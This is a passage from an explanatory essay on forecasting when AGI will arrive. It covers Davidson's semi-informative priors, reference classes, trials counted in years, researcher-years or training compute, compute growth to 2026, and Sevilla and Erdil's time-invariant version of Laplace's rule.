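The result is very sensitive to the number of technologies on the list. Candidates might include a treatment that halts ageing, a device that reads minds and fully immersive virtual reality, but there is no agreed way to decide which of them count as transformative or which have a serious field working on them. With 64 failures each and 0.5 expected successes, the limit is 1/27 for five technologies, 1/127 for ten and 1/327 for twenty. Davidson considers this class highly relevant in principle, because a method that makes absurd predictions elsewhere can't be trusted on AGI, but he gives very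 little weight to the numbers.

### Developments that transformed work and society

Some people reject AGI forecasts because the consequences would be so large. The Cold Takes blog post *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the feeling that a view is "just too wild" to be likely, even when one can't find a specific flaw in it. Davidson puts this reaction in numerical terms by arguing that if developments as large as AGI are rare, the yearly chance of AGI should be lower than the yearly chance that any development that large occurs.

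Davidson assumes that two such events have occurred. He makes the chance of one in each year proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 130 a year. Two events would produce that rate if all the progress in history amounted to about 260 years at the modern pace. Dividing two events by the roughly 12,000 years since farming began would give a chance of 1 in 6,000 a year, but this treats a year in the Stone Age like a year in the twentieth century.

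With only one such event, the limit would be 1/260. Davidson acknowledges that there may be no past development comparable to AGI, in which case the record again contains no successes and the forecaster needs a prior to interpret it. He still finds the class somewhat informative because he believes that technologies with a large impact tend to be harder to develop.

### Mathematical conjectures

Notable mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data, but they are also the least similar to AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at how long these conjectures stay open. According to Davidson, it found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. If that chance stays constant, a conjecture has even odds of being solved within about 117 years.

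Nobody picked these conjectures for their difficulty, and a yearly rate can account for the ones that remain open. But the sample still has a selection problem, because a conjecture that someone proves within a month rarely becomes notable. It therefore misses the quickest successes, whereas Davidson's list of technologies leaves out the failures.

A yearly rate also differs from a first-trial probability when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose that half of all conjectures have a 1/10 chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 1/1,000 chance. A new conjecture then has about a 1/20 chance of being solved in its first year. But the easy ones take ten years on average and the hard ones a thousand, so mathematicians solve two conjectures for every 1,010 years that conjectures spend open. That rate is only about 1/500 a year, because the hard conjectures account for most of the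 open years. The same effect could make 1/170 too low as a first-trial probability.

Davidson calls mathematical conjectures his least informative class, because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. One of the academic reviewers considered them more informative, as evidence of how often breakthroughs happen. The comparison is imperfect because a conjecture is a precise statement that one proof can settle, while AGI has to perform nearly every cognitive task within a limit on cost.

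### From four classes to one range

The table converts each figure into a chance of AGI by the end of 2036, using one virtual success and the 70 failures from 1957 to 2026.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | above 1/3,000 | above 0.3% |
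| Technologies under development now | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies under development now, stricter limit | below 1/300 | below 2.6% |
| Developments that transformed society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 without using a formula to combine these figures. He preferred the upper part of the range and said he would choose about 1/300, "perhaps higher", if he had to name one number. He thinks a reasonable person's estimate could differ from his by a factor of three or more in either direction.

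Two of the classes give some support to the top of the range, because their upper limits are near 1/100. The bottom rests almost entirely on his judgement that 100 years of serious effort should be given more than a small chance of success. A sceptic who gave the first century a 3% chance could lower the bottom to 1/3,000 without contradicting any of the data.

Davidson has also conceded that his range for the first-trial probability may be too low, because he chose it knowing that 64 years had passed without AGI. The formula already lowers the probability to account for those years, so letting them influence the first-trial probability counts them twice.

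Despite these weaknesses, every figure in the table is well below the 12.3% that Laplace's rule gives for the same period. The classes give us much better grounds for rejecting a first-trial probability of 1/2 than for choosing a replacement.

### Other classes that reviewers suggested

Reviewers proposed several alternatives, though Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities they would produce. One was to look at how long technologies took to go from first idea to realisation, such as computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Babbage designed his Analytical Engine in 1837, and Turing described his universal machine 99 years later, in 1936. Taking that as the median wait gives a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a 5.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Flight took more than 2,000 years, which gives a chance of less than 0.5%.

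Davidson's list also includes both technologies, but with very different dates. It counts flight from 1900, which gives 69 years, and computing from 1945, after the reviewers' example has ended. So two people who agree that flight is a good comparison can still disagree about whether AGI should take decades or millennia. Consistency limits the choice of dates a little. Anyone who counts flight from the Greeks should probably count AI from them too, since Greek myths included an artificial man made of bronze.

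Other suggested comparisons were hard business problems, the automation of work and the growth of the world economy. The last two are trends rather than sets of projects. If AGI means the point at which machines do 90% of present-day jobs, for example, a forecaster can measure what share of them machines do now and extend the trend. Davidson notes that when progress towards a goal is measurable, extrapolating it is often more useful than his method.

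The reviewers also mentioned extremely hard ancient ambitions, including immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. At least one of these ambitions succeeded, since people have flown to the moon. People also learned to turn one element into another. Linchuan Zhang, who helped edit the transcript of Shlegeris's talk, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (2020), added a note that people worked out alchemy in the early 1900s. The note follows a listener's question about technologies that failed to matter only because of their cost. Alchemy still counts as a failure if success requires a limit on cost, as it does in Davidson's definition of AGI.

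### Demons and other improbable events

A rule that gives AGI a fair chance because people have tried to build it might also give a fair chance to anything else people have tried. Shlegeris's example was summoning demons, which people have tried to do for thousands of years.

After 5,000 years of failed attempts to summon a demon, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 5,002 chance of success next year and a 1% chance within fifty years. This is far below its estimate for AGI because the record of failure is much longer. But most people would still consider 1% much too high. If people have attempted a hundred supernatural feats for equally long, the rule implies that about one of them will succeed in the next fifty years.

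The defence also fails for an absurd project that is new. If a cult invents a demon and spends one year trying to summon it, the rule gives a 1/3 chance of success in the second year. It is sensible to count the 5,000 years of failed attempts to summon other demons against this one, but doing so relies on a reference class, which the plain rule was supposed to do without.

In an appendix, Davidson argues that his method gives low probabilities to events like the coming of the Messiah and the discovery of the philosopher's stone if the forecaster chooses suitable inputs. No serious research field is pursuing them, so the first-trial probability should be lower. The attempts began long ago, so there are more failures to count. The forecaster should also put more initial weight on the event being impossible. For AGI, he argues, that weight should be small because the human brain shows that general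 intelligence can exist and most experts think machines could have it.

For example, suppose a forecaster starts with a 99% probability that summoning a demon is impossible, and thinks that if it is possible, the chance of success in the first year is 1/1,000. After 5,000 years of failure, her estimate for the next year is about 1 in 3.6 million. Nearly all of the difference from Laplace's figure comes from the initial 99%.

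This answers the charge that Davidson's method must treat AGI and demons alike. It doesn't give him an independent argument for AGI, because the forecaster has to decide which goals are possible before calculating. She can have good reasons for thinking AGI is possible, such as the example of the brain, but someone who rejects them can use the same formula to make AGI as unlikely as a demon. Davidson thinks a first-trial probability above 1/100 might give implausible results for other research projects, but he also admits that he couldn't find a good argument that lower values would.

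Davidson suggests that, for some events, we forecast the first clear signs instead of the event. Nobody will build a large colony on Mars without years of visible preparation, so the absence of preparations already rules out an early date. The same reasoning led Fallenstein and Mennen to forecast when there will be a clear path to AGI rather than when AGI will arrive.

### When nothing is comparable

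Issa Rice defends the plain rule for people who know of no comparable cases. Davidson had ridiculed the idea that a building which has stood for a month will probably stand for about another month. In Issawiki's entry on the argument, Rice agrees that someone who knows about other buildings should use that knowledge. But he writes that for a person who had never seen a building, the naive estimate would be "wrong but still reasonable", because with so little data every other method would also be wrong.

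Rice is right that a forecast can be reasonable and turn out badly, since a person with no information can't be blamed for missing what she had no way to know. But that doesn't make the naive estimate the only reasonable one. The same person could also use the Jeffreys prior, which gives a median wait about three times as long.

His condition is also hard to meet. Somebody who has never seen a building has probably seen trees, cliffs and caves, and knows that large solid things rarely vanish within a month. Similarly, nobody has seen AGI, but everyone who forecasts it has seen other research projects. Comparisons with those projects are loose, and allow first-year probabilities anywhere from about 1/50 to 1/3,000. But they still show that a project of this size was very unlikely to succeed in its first year, and a forecaster who knows that isn't ignorant enough to justify using the plain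 rule.

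## Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

Comparisons with past projects can correct the first-trial probability, but 1957 still counts as much as 2026 in the resulting forecasts. Davidson assumes that about ten people did AI research in 1956, and he cites a count of 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019. If reaching AGI depends on how much work people do, recent years should count far more than early ones.

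Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years changes the ratio of future trials to past failures, because a growing field does most of its work in its later years. If the work done per year grows by 10% annually for 70 years, the first 35 years contribute about 3% of the total and the last ten contribute 62%. A simple change of units, such as from years to days, hardly changes the forecast.

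### The median comes when total effort has doubled

Suppose researchers have put in a total effort E, measured in small units, without success. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that a further effort e also fails is very nearly E/(E + e), the same formula as for years. This chance is one half when e = E, so the median date for success is when total effort has doubled.

A total of calendar years takes as long to double as the record has lasted, which is why the calendar count gives a median of 71 years. A total that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + g) years. At 10% growth, that is 7.3 years, and the chance of AGI is about 9% in the next year and 61% in the next ten. Counting a growing group of observers gave the same formula and the same constant hazard rate, but the formula is better justified here because more work plausibly creates more chances to succeed.

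Shlegeris made this calculation in *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, with one draw from his urn for each year of a researcher's work. He put the median at ten years or less and called the result "insane". A ten-year median corresponds to growth of 7% a year. At that rate, the seven years from 2020 to 2026 had a 62% chance of passing without AGI, so the absence of AGI so far is only weak evidence against his estimate.

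Davidson rejects this way of counting because it concentrates the probability too narrowly. With one virtual success, about half of the probability for the total effort required falls within a single tenfold range, such as from 100,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. A field that grows by 11% a year crosses that range in 22 years. A forecaster in 1956 would therefore have had to expect AGI in one particular generation, without any grounds for it. The hazard rate is also a problem, because after 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort and constant failure, she would give AGI the same chance of arriving in the following year as before.

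### Trials as percentage increases

Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He derives this from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant, progress per unit of time is:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive when the exponent φ is above zero, and new ideas get harder to find when it is below zero. Jones argued that φ must be less than 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially in the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

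In the equation's solution, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, which is 2.01% if φ is 1/2. Davidson also assumes that every 1% increase in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which implies that all 1% increases in R have equal chances too. He concedes that this assumption isn't trivial, since equal absolute increases in A could have equal chances instead. He prefers percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires.

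Counting each 1% increase in R as a trial nearly cancels the doubling result. When R grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of 1% increases, about ten at 11% growth. The past 70 years then contain as many trials as the next 70, so Laplace's plain rule again gives a median of about 70 years. Whether a forecaster counts researchers' work in absolute amounts or in percentages therefore matters more than whether she counts years or researchers.

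Counting each 1% increase in total work as a trial also has an odd consequence in the far future. The number of AI researchers can't grow by 12.9% a year forever, since by 2100 there would be 360 million of them, about 5% of today's world population. Once the number is constant, trials become steadily rarer, because in the long run each one takes a 1% increase in the time already spent. On Davidson's central first-trial probability, this leaves a 28% chance that AGI takes more than a million years. Anyone who doubts that a large, permanent research effort could fail for so long has a reason to distrust the percentage count over long periods.

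### Setting the chance for researchers

A 1% increase in researcher-years needs its own first-trial probability. Davidson derives it from the probability for a calendar year, using the growth in research implicit in the calendar-year estimate. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. He reasons that if AI research had grown at that rate, counting researchers should give the same forecast as counting years.

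AI research grew faster. Davidson's sources put its growth anywhere between 3% and 21% a year, and he prefers a figure of about 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers over the 20 years to 2019. A year at 11% growth contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year at 4.3%. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 count as 40. With a calendar first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

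40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

The calendar count gave 4.2%. The increase depends on taking 4.3% as the normal rate, and some fields have grown by as much as 8.6%. If 8.6% were the normal rate, the figure would be only 5.1%.

Faster growth also increases the number of past failures, so no steady growth rate can raise the forecast above 20%, the same ceiling that applies when counting calendar years from 1956 with one virtual success.

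### Setting the chance for computing power

For computing power, or compute, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. He measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He would rather count all the compute used in AI research, but the largest training run is easier to measure.

Davidson sets the first-trial probability in two ways. In one, he estimates how many doublings of compute are equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 doublings, and at 11% annual growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in the same period. He therefore uses a ratio of 5, although he notes that researchers also contribute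 in ways this comparison misses.

To count trials, he starts with the compute that $1 bought in 1956 and ends with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and $4.6 million to train. For 2036, he assumes that compute will be 100 times cheaper and that the largest run will cost either $100 million or $100 billion. With a calendar first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger one. The value of a doubling of compute relative to a doubling of researcher-years matters about as much as the budget. If the two were worth the same, the chances would be 13% and 22%.

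The other way uses biology, which Davidson admits goes somewhat beyond the spirit of the method. He takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as an estimate of what matches a human brain, and considers three quantities:

- A brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. On one hypothesis, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses that much.
- All the nervous systems in evolutionary history used about 10⁴¹ FLOP. On a more conservative hypothesis, the 50% point is there.
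- Running a brain for two weeks takes about 10²¹ FLOP. If developers need at least that long to test an AGI, smaller runs had no chance of success and shouldn't count as failures.

Davidson also spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 tenfold steps between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, which gives each step 4% before he counts any failures. He averages four versions (the ratio of 5, the 30-year brain, evolution with a start at 10²¹, and the even spread) and gets 15%. The two versions that ignore every failure before training runs reached 10²¹ FLOP give the highest figures.

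### Davidson's three counts compared

His estimates for AGI by 2036 are:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The late start for the first two rows is 2000. It affects the researcher count more than the calendar count because a fast-growing field has more past failures to discard. Halving the number of virtual successes has the opposite effect, lowering the high researcher estimate from 15% to 9%. Davidson treats the two adjustments as roughly cancelling out.

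The low column hardly changes from row to row. A forecaster who thought in 1956 that AGI would take about a thousand years of ordinary effort still gives it little chance of arriving by 2036, even if she counts several years' worth of trials in each calendar year.

### Averaging and reweighting

Weighting the three counts equally gives about 8%. For his final estimate, Davidson also updates the weights based on the failures so far, as he recommends for competing first-trial probabilities.

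He uses the example of a button to show why the weights have to change. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two views: that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and that no press ever will. If she keeps the weights fixed, she gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, and so gives three silent presses in a row a 42% chance. But she also gives a 50% chance to the view that every press is silent, so three silent presses must have at least a 50% chance. To avoid this contradiction, she has to become more confident in that view after each silent press.

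For AGI, if the central calendar and researcher versions start with equal weights, the researcher version ends with 44% of the total weight. Another comparison pairs the calendar version with a compute version, in which a doubling of compute counts as much as a doubling of research. If these two start with equal weights, the compute version's weight falls to 23%, and the combined forecast drops from 13% to 8%.

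Davidson reserves the remaining weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible. These are the inputs he settled on, with weights as they stood before any failures:

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
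| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on versions with a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Yearly growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He chose the weights by intuition. The low and high columns each combine several pessimistic or optimistic choices, so he regards them as fairly extreme. The figures for 2100 are modest partly because he assumes that, after 2036, spending on the largest run stops rising and the number of researchers grows by only 4.3% a year.

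Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. This assumes that compute and research grow at the rates he forecast.

### How fast compute has grown since 2020

Compute has grown much faster than his central case assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3's training.

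A 1,700-fold increase counts as about 750 of Davidson's trials. The 64 years before GPT-3 contained about 4,100, so trials have since come more than twice as fast. The table shows how much of the growth he expected by 2036 had already happened with Grok 4.

| Davidson's case for 2036 | Cost of the largest run | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Share complete with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
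| Conservative | $100 million | 2,200 times | 770 | 97% |
| Central | $1 billion | 22,000 times | 1,000 | 74% |
| Aggressive | $100 billion | 2.2 million times | 1,470 | 51% |

The figure of 750 is a minimum, since a company may have trained a larger model without publishing enough for anyone to estimate its size. Epoch AI estimates about 10,000-fold growth since 2020, based on the trend among the five largest models at each time. That would make about 930 trials.

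Spending is also ahead of his assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, nearly five times his conservative figure for 2036 and about half his central one. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, faster than the 33% a year needed for a hundredfold improvement over 16 years.

Faster growth makes AGI more likely in each year while it lasts, but it also uses up trials that Davidson had expected to come later. With a ratio of 5, a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a $100 billion run in 2036, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 12% to 13% as of 2020 and is 6% after Grok 4. The 750 failures lowered the chance per trial by only about 7%, so nearly all of the fall comes from having half as many trials left.

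A forecaster can avoid that fall by expecting more growth than Davidson did, and recent spending gives some reason to. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers much more than a single training run, but it makes $1 billion look too low for the largest run of 2036.

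But the present pace can't last until then. Ten more years of 3.5-fold annual growth would raise the cost of a run like Grok 4 to about $135 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Growth may slow much sooner. Epoch AI found that about a third of the increase in compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, compute could grow more slowly after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

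The number of researchers is harder to check, because Davidson's data end in 2019 and mostly count papers or conference visitors instead of researchers. If growth has stayed at 11%, counting researchers gives a 5% chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036, about twice the figure from counting years for the same period.

### Whether failures per unit of compute are worth counting

The growth in compute since 2020 tests the simplest way to count it, which treats every operation as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, the median forecast for AGI would always be one doubling of compute away, and compute for leading models doubles every 5.2 months. The chance of getting from GPT-3 to Grok 4 without AGI would have been about 1 in 1,700. Under Davidson's percentage count, with a ratio of 5 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, it would have been 93%. This is strong evidence against counting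 single operations, though it doesn't show that counting percentages is right.

The case for counting percentage increases in compute is that nobody knows whether AGI needs 10²⁴ FLOP or 10⁴¹. Someone that unsure has no reason to think AGI is much more likely to arrive between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP than between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, although the later step uses ten times as much compute. But this reasoning doesn't hold as far back as 1956. A program that ran on $1 of computing that year had no realistic chance of matching a human at every cognitive task, and making it 1% larger was hardly an attempt at AGI.

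If a forecaster counts failures only from 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 came about 570 trials after the start, and the 750 trials since then make up more than half of the record, so recent failures matter more. In Davidson's evolution version, with a $100 billion run in 2036, the chance of AGI by then falls from 22% as of 2020 to 11% after Grok 4.

The largest training run is also an imperfect measure of how hard people are trying. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. A low share doesn't distort the count of trials if it stays constant, because the largest run and total compute then grow by the same percentage. But if the share halved while total compute doubled, no trials would be added. A year without a new record for the largest run also adds no trials, however many experiments researchers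 carry out.

Compute can't produce AGI without people who know how to use it, but each of Davidson's versions treats one input as the only one that matters. Averaging their forecasts doesn't fix this. For future work, he suggests a trial that combines labour and compute in one measure of effort, but that would need its own first-trial probability.

Growth in spending is also evidence of progress in AI, which the count of trials leaves out. Davidson notes that a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier systems have shown promise, since investors wouldn't fund it otherwise. His imaginary forecaster, isolated since 1956, would learn from the budgets alone that AI had started to work. She should probably raise her estimate for that reason as well as for the extra trials, but no version of the rule includes a way to calculate by how much.

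## The length of a trial and the constant chance of success: the debate of 2022

A forecaster who counts only time still has to decide how long one trial lasts. The figures for 2026 treat each calendar year as a trial, but AI research doesn't come in yearly units, and a month or a decade would fit the rule just as well. Davidson lists this as a problem with Laplace's rule because the choice changes what the rule implies about the early years of research.

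### Trials of a decade, a year or a month

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one success in the first ten years of research depends on how long a trial lasts. The chance is 1/2 if a trial lasts ten years, because the period contains one trial, and 120/121 if a trial lasts a month, because it contains 120.

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI within the next ten years, after 70 without it | Median wait after 70 years |
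|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50% | 11.1% | 80 years |
| Two years | 83% | 12.2% | 72 years |
| One year | 91% | 12.3% | 71 years |
| One month | 99% | 12.5% | 70 years |

The choice matters a great deal in the second column and hardly at all in the third. To see why, let d be the length of a trial in years and T the number of years that have passed without AGI. Laplace's formula for a longer wait then becomes:

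chance of no AGI in the next t years = (T + d)/(T + t + d)

The d comes from the imagined failure in Laplace's prior, which lasts one trial. In 1956, T was zero, so the forecast for the next ten years depended entirely on the ratio of ten years to d. By 2026, the forecaster is adding d to 70 years of real failure, so the forecast is nearly the same whether d is a month or a year. Even a d of ten years lowers the forecast by only about a tenth.

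The problem therefore returns whenever the record is short compared with the trial. It also reveals a flaw in the uniform prior as a statement of ignorance. The prior gives even odds of success on the first trial, however long a trial is. So a forecaster who switches from yearly to monthly trials changes her median wait, as of 1956, from one year to one month, although she has learned nothing about AI.

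Davidson avoids this by starting from a belief about a period of time and calculating the first-trial probability from it. In one of his examples, the forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With one virtual success, that requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 if trials are years, or 1/2,161 if they are months. Both priors have a median wait of 180 years (2,160 months). After 70 years without AGI, both give a 3.8% chance of AGI within the next ten.

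With one virtual success, the agreement is exact for trials of any length. If B is the forecaster's initial median wait for AGI, then after T years without it, the chance of no AGI in the next t years is (B + T)/(B + T + t), which doesn't depend on the length of a trial. Laplace's rule is the special case in which B equals the length of one trial. The problem of the arbitrary unit therefore results from the fault that Davidson found in the first-trial probability, and correcting that fault also solves it.

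### Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule

Choosing B requires evidence about how long such projects take. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) wanted a quick rule for forecasters who lack that evidence or don't want to spend time on it.

Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem with two seismologists, Ada and Byron, whose instruments have recorded no earthquake in ten years. The local architects want to know the chance that the next ten years will be quiet too. Ada treats the decade as one trial and answers 2/3. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and answers 11/21, or about 52%. Dividing the decade into N periods gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the periods become shorter. Sevilla and Erdil call this dependence on the length of a trial absurd and trace it to the priors. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and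 Byron gave it a 1/11 chance.

Sevilla and Erdil solve this by dropping trials and modeling earthquakes as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate λ. The chance of no event in T years is then e^(−λT), the same expression that led to Gott's formula. The forecaster doesn't know λ, so she needs a prior on it. They require this prior to be the same whether she measures λ per year or per month.

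Only one kind of prior meets that condition. Suppose f(λ) is the density that the forecaster gives to each rate, and one unit of measurement is c times another. Converting the prior from one unit to the other must give back the same function, so:

c × f(cλ) = f(λ) for every c and every λ

Setting λ to 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so f(λ) must be proportional to 1/λ. This prior is uniform over the logarithm of the rate, so only the ratios between rates matter, and converting to months doesn't change them.

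After S events in T years, the probability density for the event rate λ is proportional to λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT). Averaging over this density gives a chance of (T/(T + t))^S that no event occurs in the next t years.

Sevilla and Erdil apply this to earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Two more occurred in the roughly 12 years after one in February 2010, so the chance of none in the next 7.5 years is (12/19.5)², or 38%. Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. Almost all of the gap comes from Laplace's imagined success, since adding one success to the new formula raises the exponent to 3 and lowers the answer to 23%. The imagined success matters less when the record contains more events. With a record going back to 1906, which contains 14 such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives 44% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40%.

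The 1/λ prior breaks down for AGI because the record contains no events. With S = 0, the formula gives (T/(T + t))⁰ = 1 for any t, so AGI would never arrive. The prior is improper, and updating on 70 years without AGI does not make it proper. The Haldane prior broke down after 70 failures for the same reason.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success when none has occurred yet, which gives T/(T + t). This is Gott's formula again, and it gives AGI a 12.5% chance of arriving within ten years. They recognise that adding the virtual success only in this case would be inconsistent, because a record with one success would then lead to the same forecast as a record with none, so they advise adding it in every case.

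### Where the virtual success comes from

Sevilla and Erdil support the repair with two further derivations of T/(T + t). One, which they credit to Eric Neyman, applies Laplace's rule to trials of length d and lets d shrink to zero, so that (T + d)/(T + t + d) becomes T/(T + t). This removes the arbitrary trial length but keeps Laplace's imagined success, because the derivation uses the uniform prior for every d. A forecaster who shortens the trials in the same way but starts from the Jeffreys prior imagines half a success instead and gets a 6.5% chance of AGI within ten years.

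The other derivation uses a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. Sevilla and Erdil consider only programs that print 0 for k steps and then print 1 forever, where a 1 stands for success. A standard encoding of k gives each program a weight of about 1/k². After N zeros, the chance of at least N more is 1/2, as in Gott's formula.

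But the weight depends on how the program encodes k. A more compact code, which gives the number of digits in k and then the digits themselves, makes the weight roughly proportional to 1/(k × (log k)²). After 70 years without AGI, the chance of success within ten years is then about 3% if each step is a year and 1.3% if each step is a day. Both forecasts are much lower than 12.5%, and the result again depends on the unit of time. So the agreement with Laplace's rule comes from the choice of code and adds little support to the 12.5% figure.

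The requirement that the unit should not matter doesn't settle the number of virtual successes either. Any prior proportional to λ^(a−1), with a above zero, leads to the chance (T/(T + t))^a that also came up in Fallenstein and Mennen's work. Changing from years to months multiplies such a prior by a constant. The constant disappears when the forecaster scales the probabilities to add up to 1, and the ratio T/(T + t) is the same in every unit. Her forecast is therefore independent of the unit for every value of a:

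| Virtual successes (a) | AGI within ten years, after 70 without it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23.4% |
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 1/2 | 6.5% |
| 1/10 | 1.3% |

The prior Sevilla and Erdil derived is the case a = 0. Its weights don't change at all when the unit does, which is a stricter condition than the other priors satisfy, but it can't forecast something that has never happened. To get a usable answer, they have to replace this condition with the weaker one, which allows every forecast in the table.

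They accept that the choice of one success makes low rates unlikely without evidence, and that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They also warn against using it when the record is much shorter than the period being forecast. One month after AI research began, for example, T/(T + t) would have given a 92% chance of AGI within the next year. Laplace's rule with monthly trials would have given 86%, so removing the unit of time makes the early optimism slightly worse.

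Davidson makes the same complaint about any rule with scale invariance, the property Fallenstein and Mennen relied on. Under such a rule, success in the second year, after one year of failure, is as likely as success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. He thinks the chance in the second year should be much lower.

Both sides are right that a forecast should not depend on whether time is measured in years or months, but it can still depend on a particular length of time. A median wait of 180 years, for example, is the same belief as a median wait of 2,160 months. Sevilla and Erdil leave out any such length because they assume that the forecaster knows nothing about λ. They regard Davidson's method as a solid choice when evidence from comparable projects is available. They would like a more rigorous argument for his number of virtual successes, but their own rule also lacks one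 for its number.

### The light bulb and the lottery

None of these changes affects the assumption that the chance of success is constant. A forecaster who counts in months or uses a continuous rate still gives research in 1957 the same underlying chance of success per year as research in 2027.

In a discussion of Epoch AI's guide to the Open Philanthropy study, one reader argued that a model with a constant chance of success is worthless for AGI, because it implies that failed trials bring researchers no closer to success. Another participant replied that many models of innovation have this feature, treating each paper, patent or experiment as a lottery ticket with about the same chance of winning.

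The critic answered that winning means something different in those models. A paper wins if anyone finds a use for it, whereas AGI is one goal that people chose in advance. The earliest attempts at such a goal have practically no chance, and later ones do little better until researchers have the necessary knowledge and materials. Success then soon becomes almost inevitable.

The defender offered Thomas Edison as a counterexample. Edison tried thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb, and the defender argued that each had about the same small chance of working. The critic replied that Edison came near the end of a long effort to make electric light. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. By the early nineteenth century, Humphry Davy could make a wire glow, and inventors produced dozens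 of working designs before Edison improved on them. The critic accepted a constant chance of success only over periods much shorter than the whole effort.

The example supports each side over a different period. A constant chance of success describes Edison's search for a filament fairly well, but it describes the two thousand years before it badly. Seventy years of AI research look more like the longer history, since researchers in 1957 lacked the computers and many of the ideas used today. The constant chance is therefore wrong as a description of how research works.

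Davidson's rule can still give reasonable forecasts to someone who can't see how far the work has come. Suppose AGI is impossible until some particular year and certain in that year, which is an extreme version of the critic's account. A forecaster who doesn't know the year has to spread her probability over the possible years. If she gives each year the probability that the rule gives it, she will make the same forecasts as someone who believes in a constant but unknown chance. She will also revise them in the same way after every year without AGI, so she can't tell which account is right from a record that contains only the absence of AGI.

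The critic acknowledged that their judgement about the light bulb relied on hindsight. We now know which pieces the Greeks were missing, but nobody at the time could have listed them. The objection is therefore strongest when forecasters can tell which pieces are missing.

### Davidson's replies

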